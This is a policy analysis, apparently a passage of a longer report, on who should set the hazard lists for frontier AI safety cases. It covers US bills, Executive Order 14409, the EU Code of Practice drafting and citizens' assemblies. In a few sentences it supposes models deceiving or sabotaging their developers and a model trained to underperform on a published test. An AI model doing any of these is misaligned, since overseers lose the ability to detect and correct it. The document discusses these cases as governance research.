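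*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that Americans don't let companies decide for themselves how to secure nuclear material or handle deadly germs, and that AI should be no different: "the government defines the hazard". NIST would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to write a common hazard scale and publish it within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they already do in large banks, and check that the safeguards matched the danger.

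The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, both of which rank things by how dangerous they are. A biosafety level sets how carefully a laboratory must handle a germ, and everyone involved already agrees that infection is the hazard. An AI hazard scale would work the same way only after somebody had decided what to measure. The proposal makes that decision by having the levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also limits the examiners strictly to national security and keeps them out of content moderation, so manipulation would probably be outside their remit. The agencies would have wide power over levels and safeguards, but apparently not much over which types of hazard the scale covers. The proposal is unsigned, so readers can't tell whose priorities those three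 types reflect.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, by eleven MPs from three parties, concludes that the British government must make decisions about "the risks society should accept", that it must be accountable to Parliament for them, and that researchers should inform them. The committee again doesn't separate which risks to consider from how much risk to accept, but it clearly gives the decision to ministers rather than to Parliament itself. MPs would question a minister about the list of hazards and could vote down the legislation behind it, but they wouldn't draft the list themselves.

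The committee also doubts that one kind of rule is enough, and suggests five approaches that should work together. They include targeted legislation for known risks and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The legislation would serve as a list of hazards, and the duty would mean that a developer couldn't ignore a hazard it found merely because ministers hadn't named it.

However, Britain doesn't yet have an agency to do this work. AISI tests models and has an international reputation, but the committee stresses that AISI isn't a regulator. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so nothing guarantees that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with the company about the model's safety.

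### The coalition letter and the Senate talks

In the United States, pressure for public standards grew after incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents hacked outside systems. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and for compulsory independent audits.

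The signatories, who otherwise had little in common, included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, the campaign group Public Citizen and several organisations that work on catastrophic risks from AI. They agreed that the government should set the standards, but the letter doesn't list the hazards those standards should cover or specify whether Congress or an agency should choose them. The letter is good evidence of support for public control, but it doesn't show that the signatories agree on how to use that control. A family policy institute and an AI safety laboratory, for example, might well want different lists of hazards.

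*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill, then under negotiation, that would impose a duty of care on companies to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such proof would be something like a safety case.

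The senators described the risks differently in public. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, spoke of biological and nuclear threats. Cantwell mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat leading the negotiations for her party, referred only to "the greatest risks posed by AI models". These statements were short, so they may not show what each senator would have accepted. But a mandatory list based on Cruz's words would have left out cyberattacks, the hazard that had led the senators to negotiate.

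By the end of September the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said the two parties hadn't agreed on the bill, and any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, were still urging Congress to act.

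The delay is a problem for the argument for public control. A legislature may have the best claim to decide which hazards count and still not decide. Until it does, the developers' own lists stay in force, so supporters of public control have to say who should choose in the meantime. The three state laws are one answer, but Arnold and Amdur think states are the wrong bodies to choose because AI is so important to national security and foreign relations.

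Congress could also override the states' lists. Rozen reports that the Senate plan would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A federal list would then set out what developers must examine, and it could also determine which hazards states may no longer regulate. The signatories of the September letter wanted a federal minimum that states could add to. Illinois has already reserved AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so Chicago can't add hazards of its own.

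The order in which Congress acts also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal proposal that would override state AI laws but depends on tests and assessors that don't exist yet. The institute warns that the state laws could disappear years before the federal system works. Until then, developers might have no public list of hazards to address.

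### A list of one hazard

The White House has already chosen one hazard for testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order creates no such process for biological weapons or loss of control.

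The president chose the type of hazard that the order covers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any licensing or approval requirement, so a developer could release its model without taking part.

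This example complicates the case for letting public officials choose the hazards. The president is elected, and the NSA's director works for a government that voters can replace, so the order does reasonably well on who authorised the decision. But it does badly on fairness, because the benchmarks are secret and outsiders can't check the reasons for a designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

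The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability could help hackers, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the choice of hazards, which the order made public, or to the general rules of the review. Yet IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the White House had told a handful of technology companies the outline of its review framework without publishing the details. Those companies therefore knew more about the review than the voters who were supposed to supervise it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the details of the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

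The Federation proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They don't depend on developers' money, and some already work with the agencies involved. This would be a sensible check on the measurements, but it wouldn't help with a hazard that the president left out, because the centres would assess models only for the abilities the order covers.

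### Whether public bodies know enough

The most common objection to public control is that officials don't understand the technology well enough, and some evidence supports it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that even tests for cyberattacks and weapons are unsettled. The proposal it reviewed would have a federal AI centre called CAISI develop the methods later, together with the firms it would evaluate. Such an agency might have the legal power to write the list of hazards but get most of its ideas from the companies.

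*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, draws a more moderate conclusion. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a better argument against telling developers how to test than against telling them which hazards to test for. The three state laws the paper examines require transparency and also list hazards.

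Supporters of public control can reply that legislators can name a hazard and leave specialists to argue about how to measure it. A legislature can decide that developers should have to address biological weapons, for example, before anyone has a finished test for them. But if an agency lists a hazard for which nobody can produce convincing evidence of safety, no developer will be able to satisfy the reviewers. The list then becomes a ban unless the agency accepts weaker evidence. Whoever adds a hazard therefore has to know enough to foresee what evidence is possible, even if other people design the tests.

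A government can also hire people who know these things. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, an earlier proposal from a group of senators, would staff the oversight body with AI scientists and specialists on loan from agencies that handle biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The staff would also study unforeseen risks and report them to Congress. Britain has shown that such recruitment is possible by building AISI from nothing after 2023, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the institute's access to talent needs protection.

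The reply is very convincing for biological and nuclear weapons. Governments have spent decades studying who wants these weapons and what stops them, and much of that knowledge is secret, so an AI company may have less expertise than they do. The reply is less convincing for a model that sabotages its own developer's research, where the company has the advantage because the evidence is in its logs.

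An agency can therefore name that second kind of hazard only if somebody tells it what the logs contain. Illinois has begun to require some disclosure. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the larger ones must regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. From 2029 the agency will publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risks as the Act already defines them, and the reportable incidents mostly involve deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its developer. A company that discovered its chatbot could persuade thousands of people to give away their savings would probably not have to tell the state under these rules.

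## The case for negotiating the list, as the EU did

Developers know things about their models that officials don't, but voters can't remove a developer's safety team. Some reformers therefore propose that developers, independent experts, civil society groups and officials negotiate the hazard list together, and that a public body then accept or reject the result.

Negotiation lets officials hear from both companies and charities. A company can report a hazard it has found in its own logs, or warn that nobody could yet produce evidence about a proposed one. A children's charity can raise a danger that no engineer had thought of as a frontier risk. Companies may also comply more willingly with a list they helped to write, although they may have used their influence to make compliance easy.

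The EU negotiated its list of hazards as part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025 after nine months of drafting. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter have to report to regulators on each of their most advanced models and explain in detail why its risks are acceptable. These reports are close to safety cases, so the code's list works much like a list of hazards that a safety case must cover.

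### What the AI Act left open

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it defines the term. A risk is systemic if it meets these conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
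- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer.

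The words "specific to" caused most of the later trouble. Suppose a frontier model screens job applications and marks down people who write in a minority dialect. Much weaker models can do the same, so on a narrow reading the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and falls outside the definition. On a broad reading, the risk is systemic because so many employers now build on the same few models. The Act's preamble supports the broad reading by giving discrimination as an example of a systemic risk, but the definition itself fits the narrow one better.

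Legislators left the identification of systemic risks to a code of practice. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains why they didn't use Europe's standards bodies, which normally turn general legal requirements into technical rules. The science was young, few companies had experience managing these risks, and the obligations would apply within a year, too soon for the usual standards process.

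Public bodies kept the final say. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, organised the drafting. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission can give an approved code general validity across the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission could impose its own common rules if the code was late or inadequate.

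The companies could also threaten to stay out, because signing was voluntary. Several large developers had said they wouldn't sign an earlier draft, and a strict code that no major developer signed would have been of little use to the Commission.

### Who took part

According to CSIS, the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private and opened the process after public and political pressure. About 1,000 people and organisations attended the first full meeting in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, while 21% came from industry and 4% were developers of general-purpose models. Everyone else, including civil society groups, made up less than an eighth.

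The participants sent comments and attended meetings, and 13 chairs and vice-chairs drafted the text. The AI Office chose the drafters for their expertise and independence, and they could not have a financial interest in the outcome. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the one on technical safeguards. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who have both published research on managing frontier AI risks, were vice-chairs.

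The process was therefore closer to a very large consultation than to a negotiation. Officials alone chose the independent drafters, who decided which comments to accept. No company or charity could veto a sentence. The drafters did give reasons for their decisions. In the *Second Draft*, for example, they explained what they had changed in the hazard list and why.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the AI Office. CSIS expected "the most relevant interactions" to take place there, which would make the developers' 4% share of the seats a poor guide to their influence. Developers know best whether a proposed test is feasible, which is a good reason for officials to meet with them, but feasibility isn't the main question in deciding whether discrimination belongs on a hazard list.

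*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, cites a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings. It also reports that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct loss of transparency from around the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still think the Commission managed most of the process skilfully.

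### How six hazards became four

The list shrank between November 2024 and March 2025. The table shows what each version required. Large-scale discrimination has its own column because it caused the biggest argument.

| Version | Hazards that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
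| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider it but may conclude that it isn't systemic |

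The first draft, which was openly unfinished, let signatories add other risks and included a question for participants about what should make a risk systemic. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, worried in its *EU AI Act* comments that developers would put so much effort into the listed categories that they would neglect risks better supported by recent evidence.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) listed the considerations used to choose hazards, including how fast the harm would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, whether major international reports recognised the risk, and whether a model's developer could assess it. The draft moved automated AI research from its own heading to an example under loss of human oversight, so developers still had to examine it. It kept discrimination on the compulsory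 list but narrowed it to illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse.

The drafters also added a lower tier that included major accidents, privacy and sexual images of children. Signatories had to consider these risks when looking for further systemic ones. Large-scale discrimination was still one of the five compulsory risks in this draft, although Torchio and Goodger write that critics attacked the draft for making it optional. The drafters demoted it in the next version.

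In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, whether or not they sign the code, and that the list "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". So officials were considering taking the list away from the process they had set up to write it. They left it in the code, but the note shows how little control the participants had over what they were discussing.

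Tech Policy Press reports that by the third draft, only four risks required assessment, and discrimination had moved to the optional list. The drafters had adopted the narrow reading of the Act, so developers were to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but to select it for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

They accepted that the optional risks were serious, but argued that these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as Europe's data protection law and its rules for large online platforms.

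CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives the most detailed reply. CDT, the Center for Democracy and Technology, is a digital rights group, and it went through the other laws in turn:

- **The rest of the AI Act.** Most of its protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. A business that builds a recruitment tool may be unable to fix a bias that comes from the model.
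- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer that sells access to a model needn't run one.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** This law regulates companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

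CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. If that pattern holds generally, discrimination could pass even the narrow test. One line of research on one dialect doesn't establish that it does, but it makes the risk harder to rule out in advance.

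In late March 2025, people who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the draft presented mandatory obligations as "entirely voluntary", which they called dangerous and undemocratic (Fortune, 2025). The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. In their reading, high-impact capabilities help determine whether a model is covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses. They also cited European case law under which legislators must settle the essential rules themselves.

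Civil society groups taking part in the process also sent a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objecting that the draft had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

On the other side, Fortune reports that leading American AI firms had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act, and that some of the lawmakers suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. Torchio and Goodger write that US officials also tried to influence the code. It isn't possible to tell how much of the final wording came from each side, because the process became less transparent during these same months.

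### Four named risks and a search for others

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of July 2025, which combines a short mandatory list with an open-ended duty.

Every signatory has to treat the four named risks as systemic, even if it disagrees. The wording covers some cases that the American state laws probably miss. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the behaviour of large populations through long conversations whose influence they can't reasonably detect. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people to give up their savings would probably count, even though no single incident causes the loss. The cyberattack risk includes making large attacks easier for criminals, with no exception for attacks in which a person approves every step.

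Signatories also have to search for other systemic risks. They must start from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition and draw on the code's long list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment and concentration of power.

Suppose, for example, that some users have become delusional after months of conversation with a model that agrees with everything they say. The developer would go through these steps:

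1. It puts harm to mental health on its list of possible systemic risks, because the code gives mental health as an example.
2. It looks at incident reports, its own monitoring, what it knows about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office.
3. It studies the nature of the risk. The code's essential tests repeat the Act's definition, including the condition that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
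4. If the risk passes, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, estimates how likely and how severe it is, and decides whether it is acceptable. If the risk fails, the developer can stop.

The third step is the weak point. An older and less capable chatbot can flatter somebody into a delusion too, so the developer could decide the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. It could exclude discrimination by the same reasoning. In July the chairs repeated their narrow reading in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter. They asked the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

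The final text still ranks systemic risks in effect, though Torchio and Goodger welcome it because they think it no longer does. A developer must assess the risk of cyberattacks but can leave out discrimination if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic. Developers must also set measurable levels of capability for each named risk, while for other risks they can use different criteria if such levels don't suit. Unlike the third draft, however, the final text requires developers to examine whether discrimination is systemic before leaving it out.

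Somebody outside the company then has to check that examination. Torchio and Goodger explain that developers must document how they identified risks and publish summaries, but regulators need not receive the full report on a model until its release. The public may already be using the model by the time the AI Office thinks the developer has left out a hazard. Most new models also need independent evaluators, and part of their testing has to be open-ended. But the evaluators test the risks the developer identified, so they might not notice one it dismissed at the start.

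The resulting list is close to the industry's own lists but does not copy them. The code made manipulation a compulsory hazard three months after OpenAI had dropped it. But discrimination, the one hazard that the drafters removed from the compulsory list altogether, is also one that none of the frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI lists as a tracked hazard.

### Signatures and enforcement

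The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the hazard list. Meta refused to sign any of it.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of complying. Its framework leaves out loss of control and manipulation, and it hasn't accepted the code's position that these are systemic risks. The AI Office would have to show that they meet the Act's definition, without being able to rely on Meta's signature to the code. The Commission could strengthen the AI Office's position by giving the code general validity. Letting companies reject a negotiated list seriously limits it, because the company that most objects to including a hazard has the most reason not to sign.

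Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office gave the code's signatories a year's grace for models released after 2 August 2025, and promised to treat them more leniently when considering proceedings and fines. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will overrule a developer that decides a risk such as discrimination is not systemic. The open half of the code depends on the office's willingness to do so, because otherwise each developer would have the final say on every hazard beyond the four.

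It will also need enough staff. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had noticed that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

### Changing the code

The AI Office and the AI Board review the code regularly, and the AI Office can encourage updates when new systemic risks emerge. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. According to Torchio and Goodger, the next review is due by 2027. They want discrimination added to the appendix on systemic risks at that review, though the appendix already includes it among the examples that developers must draw on. Making it compulsory again would require adding it to the four named risks.

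Companies would have some power over any such change. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) states that signatories would still need to sign any update, a requirement that is hard to avoid in a voluntary code. A developer that objects to a fifth named risk can therefore threaten to leave, as several did during the original drafting.

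The drafters also described the code as a bridge to formal European standards. CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write many of Europe's technical standards, could then take over much of the detail, and perhaps the list of hazards.

### Who can afford to negotiate

Standards bodies have a poor record of including the people a technology might harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) write in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that these bodies consist mostly of technology industry insiders, have little experience of human rights, and give civil society very limited ways to take part. They doubt that such bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Their paper concerns the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, but choosing which hazards to list requires the same kind of value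 judgment.

They draw on research by Christine Galvagna for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The research identified several barriers to civil society groups in standard-setting. Many can't afford to take part, and some don't meet the eligibility rules. Others get in but have little status or influence, and many don't know how the process works or why it matters.

The code's drafting process removed some of these barriers. Anyone could answer the public call to participate, and independent chairs wrote the text instead of industry committees. But being allowed to participate doesn't give an organization the staff to do it. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which ranged from copyright to nuclear weapons, and two more drafts followed within four months. A large developer can assign a lawyer and an engineer to each working group, while a small charity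 may have one person for all of AI policy, who also has to read the drafts, find allies and write the comments.

The number of submissions gives only a rough idea of who managed to keep up. The drafters received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, so interest hardly fell, but these totals don't separate the largest companies from volunteer groups.

Civil society groups did gain something between March and July, when considering discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights went from optional to compulsory. It isn't clear that their place in the working groups achieved this. They were already taking part when the third draft downgraded those risks, and the text improved only after they had protested publicly alongside politicians who had written the Act. Those politicians could say with some authority what the law was supposed to mean, and they didn't need a seat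 in a working group to get the Commission's attention.

Galvagna recommends paying individuals to take part in standard-setting, widening the categories of groups that can receive funding, and setting up a central hub to help them. Funding would help with deadlines and expertise, but it wouldn't give charities a power comparable to a developer's ability to walk away from the negotiations. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to adopt official rules on transparency and fair representation before it drafts another code. No EU legislation currently governs how a code is developed, so the Commission could run the next revision with fewer open meetings than the last.

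## The case for giving the public a say

The EU's drafters heard from charities that spoke on the public's behalf. The argument for asking the public directly is that people exposed to a risk should help decide whether anyone examines it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Across 24 types of risk, the experts mostly agreed that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. So the people who would suffer most of the harm aren't the ones who can do most to prevent it. One expert warned that making affected people responsible would put accountability in the wrong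 place. That is a fair concern, but telling a regulator which dangers to look into is a much smaller job than preventing them.

### Consent, knowledge and values

The argument from consent depends on the difference between risks people take and risks that others impose on them. A climber accepts the chance of a fall, but somebody who catches an engineered virus on a bus never agreed to that risk. Asking everyone individually would not work, because a single refusal would block every model in the country. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the use of personal data by proposing that assemblies of randomly chosen citizens give consent collectively.

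This is an imperfect substitute, since people who weren't selected haven't agreed to anything. But the case for giving the public a say over hazard lists doesn't have to justify a veto. People can't sensibly accept or refuse a risk that nobody has examined, so those who would bear it have a good claim to have it examined first.

Ordinary people also know things that experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, because they assumed the soil would trap the radioactive caesium, as clay does. But the soil was peaty, and some restrictions lasted 26 years. The farmers, who knew the land and how their animals grazed, could see that some of the scientists' experiments wouldn't work there.

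People affected by an AI system may notice hazards that its developer misses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes evidence of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The workers are likely to notice this before the developer does. The family of someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may also see a hazard that never appears in a laboratory test. But people don't learn from daily life how a model might help to make a virus more infectious, so this argument supports a much larger public role for harms from ordinary use than for weapons.

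The third argument is that a hazard list contains value judgments that expertise can't settle. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) use "normative ambiguity" to mean disagreement about which values and concepts people should apply when they assess a risk. For example, a developer can test whether a model is fair, but there are several measures of fairness, and they rest on different ideas of justice. Choosing a measure is therefore a decision about values, even if the test produces a precise number.

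Orwat and colleagues count the decision to include or omit a risk among these value judgments. They also warn that people tend to ignore risks that nobody has quantified, which is a problem for any list that, like OpenAI's, includes only measurable hazards. They want such decisions to go through democratic processes that involve both elected politicians and the people affected. They were writing about the EU's original proposal for the AI Act and its effects on fundamental rights, where ambiguity is greatest. People disagree about what violates human dignity, but hardly anyone disputes that a pandemic is harmful, so the argument is stronger for discrimination or manipulation than for biological weapons.

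### What the public means by risk

Research on risk perception suggests that experts and the public often disagree because they are judging different things. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The lay groups also cared about whether a danger was unfamiliar, whether people could control it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lacked information, but that their idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts usually left out.

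A list based on annual deaths would be almost useless for frontier AI, because the worst events people fear from it haven't happened. The public's way of thinking is clearly useful here, but it can also lead people to underrate dull dangers. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh.

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, recommended that expert analysis and discussion with affected people inform each other from the moment officials define the problem. For AI, that would mean involving the public before anyone settles the list of hazards. If officials wait until the experts have finished measuring, the public can comment on the measurements only after others have chosen what to measure.

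### Four ways to take part

In a hypothetical case, a woman's father gives away his savings after weeks of friendly conversation with a chatbot. Her country's regulator has a list of hazards that safety cases must cover, and she wants it to add manipulation. How much she can do depends on the regulator's procedure for changing the list.

In a consultation, the regulator publishes a draft list of hazards and members of the public send in comments. Officials may read the comments carefully, but they usually don't have to answer them or change anything.

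A lottery selects the members of a citizens' assembly, so people can't apply for a place. According to *From Clicks to Consensus*, organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw from those who accept so that the group resembles the population. A large assembly has about 100 members and meets for about 20 days. If the assembly recommends adding manipulation to the hazards a safety case must cover, the regulator can still refuse, unless it promised beforehand to accept the result.

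**A seat on an advisory board** lets her read drafts early and keep raising the subject for years. But she has only one voice among many, and the regulator, which probably chose the other members, may ignore the board's advice.

A right to petition lets a member of the public submit a description of a hazard, such as manipulation, with her evidence. By a fixed date, the regulator must either start the process of adding it to the hazards a safety case must cover or refuse in writing, with reasons. She gets no vote, but she doesn't have to wait for an invitation.

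American federal law already has a version of the last procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people can petition an agency to issue or change a rule, and an agency that refuses generally has to explain why. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that its reasons weren't good enough under the law. The case shows that a petition can force an agency to reconsider a hazard it has declined to regulate. But the process took more than seven years, so a petition right for AI would need short deadlines. It would also work only where an agency controls the list of hazards, which isn't so in Illinois, where the list is in a statute that no agency can rewrite.

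Consultation is the cheapest method, and its record on AI is poor. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how three governments asked for comments on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published its final plan six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content unchanged.

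Aaronson and Moreno assessed the three governments against a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to letting them make the final decision. They found that all three informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged what it had told them, but judged that none was truly responsive. Australia came closest, because it published an account of what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group partly in response. Even so, people who wrote in about a danger did not get a decision about it.

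### What people worry about

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss exercise that combined a survey with an assembly. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them.

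In the survey, 81% of people were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about loss of privacy, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses, and 50% about biased decisions. People were responding to six options written by the organisers, who didn't list biological weapons separately.

The 40 members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a task force against cybercrime, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Loss of control wasn't one of the five issues, although the members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The organisers had asked for concrete proposals, which may have favoured more familiar problems.

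The choice of host may also affect an assembly's conclusions. An EPFL professor gave the introductory talk, and the members finished with a more favourable view of AI on average. Among other things, they proposed lasting funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them. Still, a regulator holding an assembly on hazards would be wise to let critics of the industry choose some of the speakers.

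Experts share more of these worries than one might expect. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick three top concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 27%, followed by concentration of power at 24% and disinformation at 22%. The Swiss public also put malicious use first, and put disinformation second. But the two groups answered different questions about different lists, so the rankings are not exactly comparable.

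American data allow a closer comparison, though they are older. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, and also surveyed AI experts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report how many in each group were extremely or very concerned about the same problems:

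| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

The public was much more worried than the experts about jobs and human connection, but not about bias or false information. A regulator that consulted only these experts would probably have put jobs near the bottom, but one that consulted Saeri and colleagues' experts might not have. Those experts gave inequality and unemployment a better than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. The gap between experts and the public therefore depends partly on which experts somebody asks, and how.

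Giving the public a say wouldn't necessarily remove catastrophes from the list of hazards, because many people worry about them as well as about everyday harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, although they worried more about people using it to harm others. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier study in which American voters thought society-wide risks from AI were more likely and more damaging than experts did.

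### What happened to the results

No regulator appears to have changed a mandatory hazard list because of any of these exercises. The Swiss proposals aren't binding, and EPFL describes them as a basis for further academic and political work.

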